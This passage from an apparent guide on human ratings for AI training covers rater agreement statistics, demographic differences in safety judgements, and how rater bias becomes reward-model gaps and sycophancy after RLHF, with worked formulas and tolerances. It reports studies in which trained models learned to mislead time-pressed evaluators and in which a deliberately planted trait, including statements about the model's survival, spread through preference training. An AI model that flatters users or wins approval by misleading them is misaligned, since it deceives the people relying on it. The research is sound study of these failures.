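Po is the share of transcripts on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at random but as often as they do now. For these two raters both are 0.905, so kappa is 0. Fleiss's kappa extends this measure to several raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can treat a three-step gap between ratings as worse than a one-step gap.

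Raters can agree more while missing more harm. In the example, if two raters make their mistakes independently, kappa is 0.46 under A and 0.59 under B. It is higher under B because those raters rarely raise false alarms. Kappa would be 1 if raters under B all flagged the same nine harmless transcripts and all missed the same 30 harms, perhaps because the model had opened each reply with a warning.

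Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because kappa depends on how common harm is as well as on how good the raters are. Raters with A's error rates would have a kappa of 0.58 if half the transcripts were harmful, 0.46 if 10% were, and 0.18 if 2% were.

For their 2022 red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 transcripts, half from a model only prompted to be harmless and half from one trained with human feedback. They described agreement among the raters, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.55, as poor to fair, and suspected that some raters lacked the knowledge to judge the transcripts. A crowdworker who knows no chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making methamphetamine would work, and may flag useless instructions or pass working ones. Kappa was also somewhat higher among the three reviewers alone than with the attacker included, which suggests that attackers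 may judge their own success by a different standard. The study's main success rates came from the attackers' own scores, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so a few lenient or boastful attackers could shift the result.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Google DeepMind, found similar agreement with a more elaborate procedure. Its raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers considered this agreement reasonable and comparable to earlier work. But the two studies used different coefficients, policies and models, so their raters may not have been equally accurate despite the similar figures.

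### Strict raters and inconsistent raters

Recent research has examined which raters are strict and why. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). They rated requests to an AI, not its replies, so the results are better evidence of how people judge harm in general than of how they judge a model's conduct.

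Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children or self-harm, explained about 27% of the variance in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race did not predict ratings by itself. The researchers point out that most of the variation lay between prompts, which limited how much traits could explain. They had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, so raters would probably disagree less about ordinary traffic.

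If traits explain so little, a programme cannot predict a rater's strictness from a demographic form, but it could check how consistently the rater judges. As described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers split raters at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five raters from each half, and compared their majority verdicts with those of the whole pool. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% may be the sum of these two separate comparisons, which comes to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but the paper does not explain the figure. The 13.2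 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Even 17 flips may overstate the effect of inconsistency. On borderline prompts, which make up most of PluriHarms, five raters will often reach a different majority from the whole pool. The relevant baseline is the number of prompts that would flip if the researchers removed half the raters at random.

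The inconsistency score is also open to question. It measures how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of prompts that the same person rated. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a high score will look more consistent than one who separates a researcher's question from a request for methods, even though that distinction may be correct. The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a permissive bias among unreliable people, but some of those raters may have been drawing such distinctions. Because the more and less consistent halves differ in strictness, a programme that screens its raters will still change its results by choosing whom to keep. Without gold ratings, it can't tell which half is more accurate.

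The same paper has more direct evidence of unreliable ratings. It compares the scores that one person gave to two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical wording. These comparisons come from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent. A programme can get better evidence about its own raters by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between.

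### DICES, and the distance between experts and the crowd

Earlier studies had found that raters' backgrounds affect how they label hate speech and toxic language. In 2023, Google researchers published a group of studies of whether the same is true when raters judge the safety of chatbot conversations. One of them, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), used about 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations, where most projects collect three to five. The "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly equal on about a quarter of the conversations. Small panels are unreliable on such items. If 45% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of a five-person panel will do so 41% of the time.

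The researchers repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions could be a tiny share of a rater's answers, because raters answered 25 questions on each conversation and typically judged hundreds of conversations.

The same programme of work produced DICES, a public dataset for studying disagreement about safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts, both sampled from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The smaller part has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 American raters. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of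 these raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They later removed 19 of them for poor work, such as answering too fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

Raters of the smaller part answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". This rule makes false alarms more likely. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, will rate 15% of harmless replies unsafe.

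The 350 conversations also have expert labels. A trust-and-safety specialist rated each one, and a pool of five experts then verified the rating. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% it was the reverse. Random errors would not normally produce such a lopsided result in the majority vote of about 100 people.

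The miss rate this implies depends on how many conversations the experts considered unsafe. The researchers aimed for a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts called half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority missed about 60% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. It missed that many even though a single "yes" was enough to make a rater's verdict unsafe.

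The experts are a reasonable standard for judging whether raters apply company policy correctly. They write their company's rater guidelines, so a crowd that disagrees with them is applying the policy wrongly or was never told it clearly. The experts are less obviously right about what would hurt or offend the public. Aroyo and Taylor's group avoided the word "bias" for differences between raters and preferred to treat them as diversity. That suits questions on which people with different values can reasonably disagree, but not factual questions such as whether a medical claim is false.

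### One conversation, two readings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In their opening example, a user proposes going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

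On one reading, the Black raters were biased because they reacted to a painful word, when the chatbot had only produced a stock pleasantry without understanding the message. On the other, the White raters lacked relevant knowledge or failed to apply it. Lynching was a means of racial terror in the United States, and a chatbot that responds to it with enthusiasm has done something seriously wrong. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of violence against Black Americans explain the difference, but they did not test this hypothesis.

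The percentages cannot settle this, because they only compare the two groups with each other. They are also imprecise. With so few raters, the 95% interval for the 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. The gap is probably larger than in most conversations, because the researchers picked this one as an illustration.

Their full analysis covered 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. It used a multilevel model, which in simplified form is:

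tendency to say "unsafe" = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + effects of the rater's demographic traits

Here αᵢ is rater i's general strictness, and γⱼ is how unsafe conversation j seems to raters in general. Without these terms, the effect of a few strict raters or a few shocking conversations could be mistaken for a difference between groups.

With the other traits held constant, race had no clear effect by itself for any of the main groups, but it mattered in combination with other factors. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. However, adding the combinations of traits hardly improved the model's predictions, and some of the groups were very small. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about the direction. In one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but in the discussion, younger raters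 found more conversations unsafe. The lack of a general race effect fits the PluriHarms results. Race could still produce a large gap on a few conversations where one group knows more, since such gaps disappear in an average over many topics.

One result comes closer to separating strictness from knowledge. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% on conversations that experts had rated benign to 53% on those rated extremely harmful, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. Raters who were merely strict would have flagged more of both kinds. The pattern suggests that the Indigenous raters were better at recognizing what the experts considered harmful, though there were only ten of them.

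A programme could apply the same logic to the lynching example by collecting many conversations that touch on racial violence, some harmful and some not, such as a proper history lesson. A panel that knows both the history and the company's policy would set the gold ratings without seeing how any group had rated the replies. If Black raters flagged more of the harmful replies but no more of the history lessons, the White raters had been missing some of the harm. If Black raters also flagged more of the history lessons, at least part of the gap would come from a stricter cut-off or a reaction to the word "lynching" itself.

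If the experts on the panel had the same gap in knowledge as the White raters, their verdicts would make the Black raters look biased. The programme could therefore also give a random half of the raters a short note on the history before they judge. If White raters who read the note moved towards the Black raters' verdicts, that would support the view that the raters disagree because of a gap in knowledge, although the note might also hint at which answer the programme wants. Including the note with the history lessons as well would help to detect this, because raters who were only taking the hint would start to flag those too.

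It is also possible that neither group is wrong. If the policy does not say whether a chatbot is at fault when it misses the meaning of an offensive remark, the groups may be applying different, equally permissible standards. The programme would then have to decide which standard it wants and write it into the instructions.

Until it has such evidence, a programme should be careful about screening out raters who disagree with the majority. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement as one warning sign of an unreliable rater, but inspected each person's answers before removing anyone. An automatic rule could remove the raters who recognize a harm that most others miss.

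### How STAR handled disagreement

Weidinger and colleagues chose raters for their relevant knowledge. In January 2024 they collected 8,360 red-team dialogues, each an attempt to make a model break one rule of a safety policy. Medical professionals judged dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Members of a demographic group normally rated the dialogues in which an attacker had tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about that group.

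Two raters rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both sets of reasons, then added a rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings, so later users of the data can see that the raters disagreed.

To test the effect of matching raters to groups, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the dialogues. Members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of dialogues, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined figures are less certain because the paper's text gives 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% for outsiders. Neither outsider figure can be the average of the two categories, since outsiders'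 rate was 41% in both.

The written reasons suggest that the two sets of raters applied different tests. Members more often flagged indirect references to their group and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often flagged a model for failing to challenge a user's offensive statement, and more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as grounds for calling a dialogue safe. A single adjustment for strictness would not remove these differences. The study also had no independent gold ratings, so the extra hate speech that members found could include both false alarms and harms that outsiders missed.

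Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. Raters differed on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and on whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it. A programme can fix these gaps by deciding how it wants such cases rated and telling raters. An alpha of 0.50 would not have revealed them.

There is less evidence for the arbitration. The researchers read a sample of the explanations and found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. They did not measure whether the arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate, and an arbitrator could be swayed by the better-written argument.

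The trigger also misses some important cases. One rater may choose "probably not broken" and the other "probably broken", which are opposite verdicts but only one step apart, so nobody arbitrates. Nobody arbitrates when both raters miss the same harm, either. If each misses 30% of harms independently, both will miss 9%. If they miss them for a shared reason, such as trusting a disclaimer, both could miss the same 30%, and the programme would record those dialogues as agreed to be safe. To find them, it has to send a better-informed reviewer a random sample of agreed verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

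## How rater bias passes into a trained model

Random errors in raters' labels, such as accidental clicks, shrink the gaps between answers' scores in a reward model but don't change which answer is ahead, as long as they reverse fewer than half the labels. Suppose 90% of raters would choose the better of two answers, but accidental clicks then reverse 30% of all labels. The better answer now wins only 66% of the time, and its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66. A shared bias, however, raises the score of every answer that has the favoured feature, so a worse answer can overtake a better one.

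The overall error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of comparison. Suppose a programme collects 10,000 labels, and 2,000 of them compare an answer that corrects a mistaken user with one that agrees. Raters wrongly choose the agreeing answer in 1,200 of those 2,000 comparisons and make no other mistakes. Only 12% of all labels are wrong, yet the reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 higher than correction. If the same 1,200 mistakes were spread evenly across all 10,000 labels, raters would choose the correcting answer in 88% of its comparisons.

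### What random error costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added random errors to preference labels to measure their effect. The correct labels came from a reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of these labels and trained a smaller model on the result, once for summarising Reddit posts and once for dialogue. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as training with a separate reward model but trains the language model directly on the labels. They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above one from the same model before this training.

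When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons, so training still helped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse.

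Error rates in ordinary programmes may be close to the more harmful end of this range. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagree with the ground truth, though some of that disagreement could be bias. The models in the experiment were small, so the harm may start to increase at different error rates in other systems.

The researchers tried three types of error. The first gave each label the same chance of being reversed, the second made mistakes more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and the third added a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. But none of the three depended on a feature of the response, such as its length or its agreement with the user. The conclusion therefore holds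 for random error and cannot be extended to bias.

Discarding labels on close calls helped against the two types of error that depended on the answers' scores, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against uniform reversals, which are no more common on close calls than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues identified close calls using the correct scores, which a real programme does not have. If a programme used its own reward model, it would keep the labels the model was most confident about, and a biased reward model can be confident about wrong labels.

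Reducing random error can also strengthen a bias in the labels used to train the reward model. If 55% of careful raters would choose an answer that agrees with the user, accidental clicks that reverse 30% of labels lower that share to 52%. Removing those errors restores the share to 55%. Greater care strengthens every tendency that raters share, including their biases, so a programme that makes its raters more careful should measure their bias again afterwards.

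### When errors have a common cause

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies mistakes raters make because they lack ability. Small language models stood in for human raters and supervised larger models on maths problems, database queries and general instructions. The small models first wrote example answers to train a larger model, then chose the better answer from pairs it produced. Training on the examples worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small ones. Preference training on the small models' choices then brought little or no further gain, and sometimes made performance worse.

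The researchers suggest that a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model let training overfit to the small models' mistaken choices, while a strong penalty kept the larger model from changing enough to lose the errors it had picked up from the examples. When they replaced the small models' choices with correct ones, preference training helped again.

This result is worse than that of Gao and colleagues, whose models still improved with 45% of labels wrong. The kind of error might explain the difference, because Ye and colleagues expected mistakes in their setting to be systematic, arising from failures of reasoning. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, and Ye and colleagues' models started out worse because of the faulty examples, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

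Human raters under time pressure did better than the small models. Online workers had 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers to an everyday instruction. Training on their choices improved the model slowly when the penalty was strong, and quickly but only up to a point when it was weak. Ye and colleagues note that this resembled their simulations with reliable choices, which suggests such answers are easy to compare even in a hurry. The failure of preference training in their simulations is therefore more a warning about tasks raters can't judge well than about rushed raters.

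*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that reward models can stay accurate despite systematic errors in their training labels. The researchers trained reward models on preferences graded on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They then moved labels by one level, which they called systematic shift noise. When they moved every label, the reward model averaged 84.6% on a standard test of accuracy, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. The average fell to 75.7% when they instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, and to 53.2% when they replaced all of them.

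The shift moved each label up or down with equal probability, so the errors tended to cancel. Despite its name, it was therefore not a systematic bias in the sense used here. Moving a label by one level could also turn a slight preference into a tie, but it could not reverse a preference. The experiment is good evidence that reward models can work despite imprecise grades, but it did not test raters who favour one kind of response.

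Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the result to the cut-offs between grades, which their reward model learns from the data. Learned cut-offs could plausibly correct for raters who exaggerate every preference, but not for raters who favour responses that agree with the user. That bias moves the label towards whichever response agrees, and the cut-offs are the same for every pair.

### From a tilt in the labels to a gap in the scores

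*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically what happens when raters lean towards agreement. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for the training process described at the start.

Their argument starts with a single prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Draw one of each, with the probabilities the model itself would give them, and let p be the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. The raters' tilt on this prompt is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

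B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly will therefore score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by B, on average. If 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every pair, B is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

Averaging log-odds can give the opposite result from averaging percentages, because a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones. Suppose 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer on nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% choose it on the tenth, where it is absurd. Raters choose agreement 50.5% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.04, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher. Pooling all votes into one percentage, as in the earlier stance-reversal example, is a good approximation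 only when the pairs are similar. Otherwise the programme needs enough raters on each pair to estimate that pair's log-odds.

The tilt can have at least two sources. Raters may prefer an answer that sounds supportive even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception and choose the answer they think is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second source makes bias worse when people judge answers to their own prompts. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. No one appears to have tested the conjecture by having prompt writers and outsiders judge the same answers.

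### From a gap in the scores to a change in behaviour

In the last stage of training, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model determines how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Shapira and colleagues write that weight as 1/β, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure. If training reached the exact optimum, it would multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. The share of answers that agree with the user would change by:

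change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. Because the user's belief is false, any rise in agreement is a rise in sycophancy.

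The calculation is simple if every agreeing answer outscores every correcting answer by the same gap:

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time (odds of 0.43), and 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every pair. The gap is 0.20. At an optimisation pressure of 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.22 to 0.52, and the trained model agrees 34% of the time. At a pressure of 10, the factor is 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4. The odds rise to 3.2, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

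The table gives the result for other levels of bias, with the same starting model.

| Raters who choose the agreeing answer | Agreement at pressure 1 | Agreement at pressure 5 | Agreement at pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 52% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

A slight rater bias toward corrections therefore helps as much as an equal bias toward agreement harms. At a pressure of 10, reducing how often raters prefer agreement from 55% to 45% lowers the trained model's agreement from 76% to 5%. The same formula can be solved for the maximum rater bias that keeps the model's sycophancy within a given limit.

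Pressure also determines whether the model ends up more biased than its raters. If the starting model agreed half the time, a pressure of 1 would bring it to 55%, the raters' own rate, and any higher pressure would take it above that rate. Pressures above 1 are common in experiments. Ye and colleagues, for example, used penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 with human raters, which correspond to pressures from 100 down to 1. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, though, so the formula may overstate how far a model moves.

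Training raises the rate of agreement with mistaken users less when the starting model rarely agrees with them. If it agrees 1% of the time, a pressure of 10 raises that to 7%. When pressure is low, the change is roughly β × P × (1 − P) × B, where P is the starting rate of agreement, so the change is largest for a model that agrees about half the time. This is one reason to include prompts on which the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't when checking for sycophancy.

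The calculation changes if scores vary within each kind of answer, because strong pressure favours the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are charming and score 3. Raters choose the correction about 70% of the time, and corrections score higher on average. At a pressure of 1, training reduces agreement from 30% to 24%. At a pressure of 2, agreement rises to 55%, because the charming answers now carry much more weight. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example in which the corrections have the rare high scores, so stronger pressure makes the model less sycophantic. A programme that checks only the average tilt could miss either effect.

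Developers can also select for high scores without further training, by drawing N answers from the model and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). Only the order of the scores matters, so a small gap can have a large effect. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, the best of four answers from the model that agrees 30% of the time will agree 76% of the time, because a correction is returned only if all four answers are corrections. In practice, the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, which weakens the effect.

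### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models to see whether such gaps exist in practice. They used factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to measure sycophancy. In some, the user suggests an answer. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's previous answer.

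For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

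Some of the gap may reflect style, because an answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more assured than one written to correct them. The researchers did not control for length or positive tone. One of their published prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer. If the total includes those prompts, some of the agreement that the models rewarded was justified.

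The test also involved no raters. The reward models had been trained on people's choices, but the researchers did not measure how strongly those people favoured agreement. The result shows that reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistake, but not how much of that preference came from the people's choices.

A further experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then used best-of-N sampling on answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers. But it does show that a gap measured on one language model's answers can predict how selection changes sycophancy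 in another's.

The researchers also compared the second language model with a version trained with reinforcement learning and found the trained version more sycophantic, though this is only one pair of models. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so you would not expect this result from counting prompts alone. The overall effect of training depends on how large the score gaps are and how often the starting model agrees on each prompt, so a few prompts with large gaps can outweigh many with small ones.

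### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes an ideal case with unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats every answer as either agreeing or correcting, although an answer can do some of both.

The exact match between tilt and gap also assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which log-odds add up. If A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, A must beat C by 1. When choices don't fit this pattern, no set of scores can match them all, and the gap in the reward model's scores may differ from the raters' tilt. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the tilt favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores corrections slightly higher.

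They also prove that the gap must favour agreement if the tilt is large enough:

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions of how raters choose between an agreeing and a correcting answer. The true and predicted probabilities must all lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.20 meets the condition only when the predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. Few programmes could show that their reward model is this accurate. So for a small tilt, the theory gives the likely direction of the effect but does not guarantee it, and a programme should measure the gap in its reward model's scores as well as the tilt in its labels.

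These limits apply more to the size of the predicted change than to the basic mechanism. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so if agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, training will make agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent this increase.

### Answers that win for the wrong reasons

Developers can test for a known bias such as sycophancy, but training can also reward rater errors that nobody thought to list. Suppose answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and raters share misjudgements, unrelated to quality, that shift the scores by just as much. If a developer returns the highest-scoring of 16 answers, its score will be about 2.5 above the average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above. The other half of the apparent gain comes from raters' mistakes.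 Stronger selection increases both parts, and the developer sees only their sum.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that after ordinary preference training on reading comprehension and programming tasks, models' answers convinced human evaluators more often without being correct more often. Evaluators working under a time limit also accepted more of the wrong answers than they had before the training. The researchers had not trained the models to mislead anyone, but the training favoured answers that people approved of, including some with errors they did not notice. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

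Raters can also pass on an unwanted trait without making a mistake. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning the word "AI", while the other was poorer and left the word out. They had GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and kept the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt as a preference pair.

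When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that were similar except for the word "AI", it preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. But the better answers in the training data usually contained it. In 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the winning answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the losing answer did. When people labelled answers under the same procedure, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. The reward model could not separate the word's effect on the ranking from that of quality, so it learned to reward both. In new pairs with otherwise similar content, it gave the higher score to the version containing "AI" 76.9% of the time.

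Training then enlarged the effect. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100% with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The researchers produced similar increases in nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and statements about the model's survival.

Independent reward models did not prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried four that gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar, but best-of-N sampling with these models still made the word more common. The covariance from the sycophancy theory explains this, because selection makes a trait more common when it goes together with high scores among the answers the model actually produces. If the highest-scoring answers all mention "AI", choosing them also chooses the word, even when the reward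 model slightly lowers an answer's score for including it.

The trait did not spread when the researchers made answers with and without it about equally good, so its link to quality was essential. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling still raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%. Contamination from another source can also spread a trait. When pairs in which only the winner had the trait made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset, best-of-N sampling increased the trait about as much as it had with the original data.

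The researchers started with a model they had built to link a trait to quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also showed a political lean, which suggests that unwanted traits can accompany good ones even when no one links them deliberately. Even so, a keyword that appears mainly in good answers has an unusually clear link to quality, and weaker or less consistent links would probably spread more slowly.

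Collecting new labels after training was a slow remedy in this experiment. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new labels on the trained model's answers, retrained the reward model and started the language model's training again. The trait spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. By the fifth round it spread much more slowly, because so many of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers that the labels no longer favoured it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

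Better rater instructions would have helped little unless they told raters to penalise the trait, which their writers could do only if they knew about it. Both the raters and the four independent reward models would have passed a matched-pair test. To catch a trait that spreads this way, a developer has to compare the model's answers before and after training and look for features that have become more common without anyone intending it.

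## Setting a tolerance

A tolerance is the largest residual bias that a programme will accept in its raters for a stated use. The programme should set it before measuring their bias, because someone who has already seen a result of 54% can usually find a reason why it is close enough to 50%.

The same bias can be harmless in one use and serious in another, so the people setting a tolerance first name the use and the harm that bias would do there. They choose the largest effect they would accept, such as three more sycophantic answers in every hundred, and work out how much bias in raters' choices would produce it. They then check whether they can afford enough labels to measure a bias that small. If they can't, they have to look for it later, in the reward model or the trained model.

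Choosing the largest acceptable effect requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics alone. A developer can approach this by asking how large an effect would lead it to delay a release or retrain the model. If an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day from users with a mistaken belief, each extra percentage point of agreement means it confirms a mistaken belief 1,000 more times a day. A developer might accept that for film trivia but not for drug doses, and would then need a separate tolerance for each.

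### Ranking models

When raters compare two models, a bias is harmful if it makes the worse model win. This can happen only if the models differ in the feature that raters favour. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, 6 points above an even split. If the models are equally good and model X writes the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, the bias adds about 6 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 2.4 points to X's win rate. If each model writes the longer answer half the time, the bias adds nothing.

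Suppose the developer will switch to model X if it wins 54% of comparisons, and wants bias to account for at most one of the four points above 50%. One point of bias in the win rate corresponds to a tilt of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 points, so raters may choose the longer of two equally good answers up to 52.5% of the time. About 1,500 labels give a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, and most programmes could afford that many.

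The limit applies only to this pair of models. If the next candidate writes the longer answer 90% of the time, the permitted tilt falls to 1.25 points. The calculation is also too lenient when a developer picks the best of 50 versions of a model by win rate, because choosing this way selects for whatever raters wrongly favour, much as training does.

### Training a reward model

Training can enlarge a tilt, so the tolerance has to allow for optimisation pressure. In the simplest version of the theory described earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where β is the pressure and the gap in scores equals the raters' tilt in log-odds. Solving for the tilt gives:

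largest tilt = ln(highest acceptable odds / starting odds) / β

Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and the developer will accept 33% after training. The odds of agreeing may then rise from 0.429 to 0.493, a ratio of 1.149. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.139, and dividing it by the pressure gives the permitted tilt.

| Optimisation pressure | Largest tilt, in log-odds | Raters may choose the agreeing answer | Independent labels needed |
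|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 53.5% | 800 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 51.7% | 3,200 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 50.7% | 19,900 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 50.35% | 79,400 |

The last column gives the number of labels at which the 95% margin of error equals the tolerated distance from 50%. This number rises with the square of the pressure, so ten times the pressure requires a hundred times as many labels.

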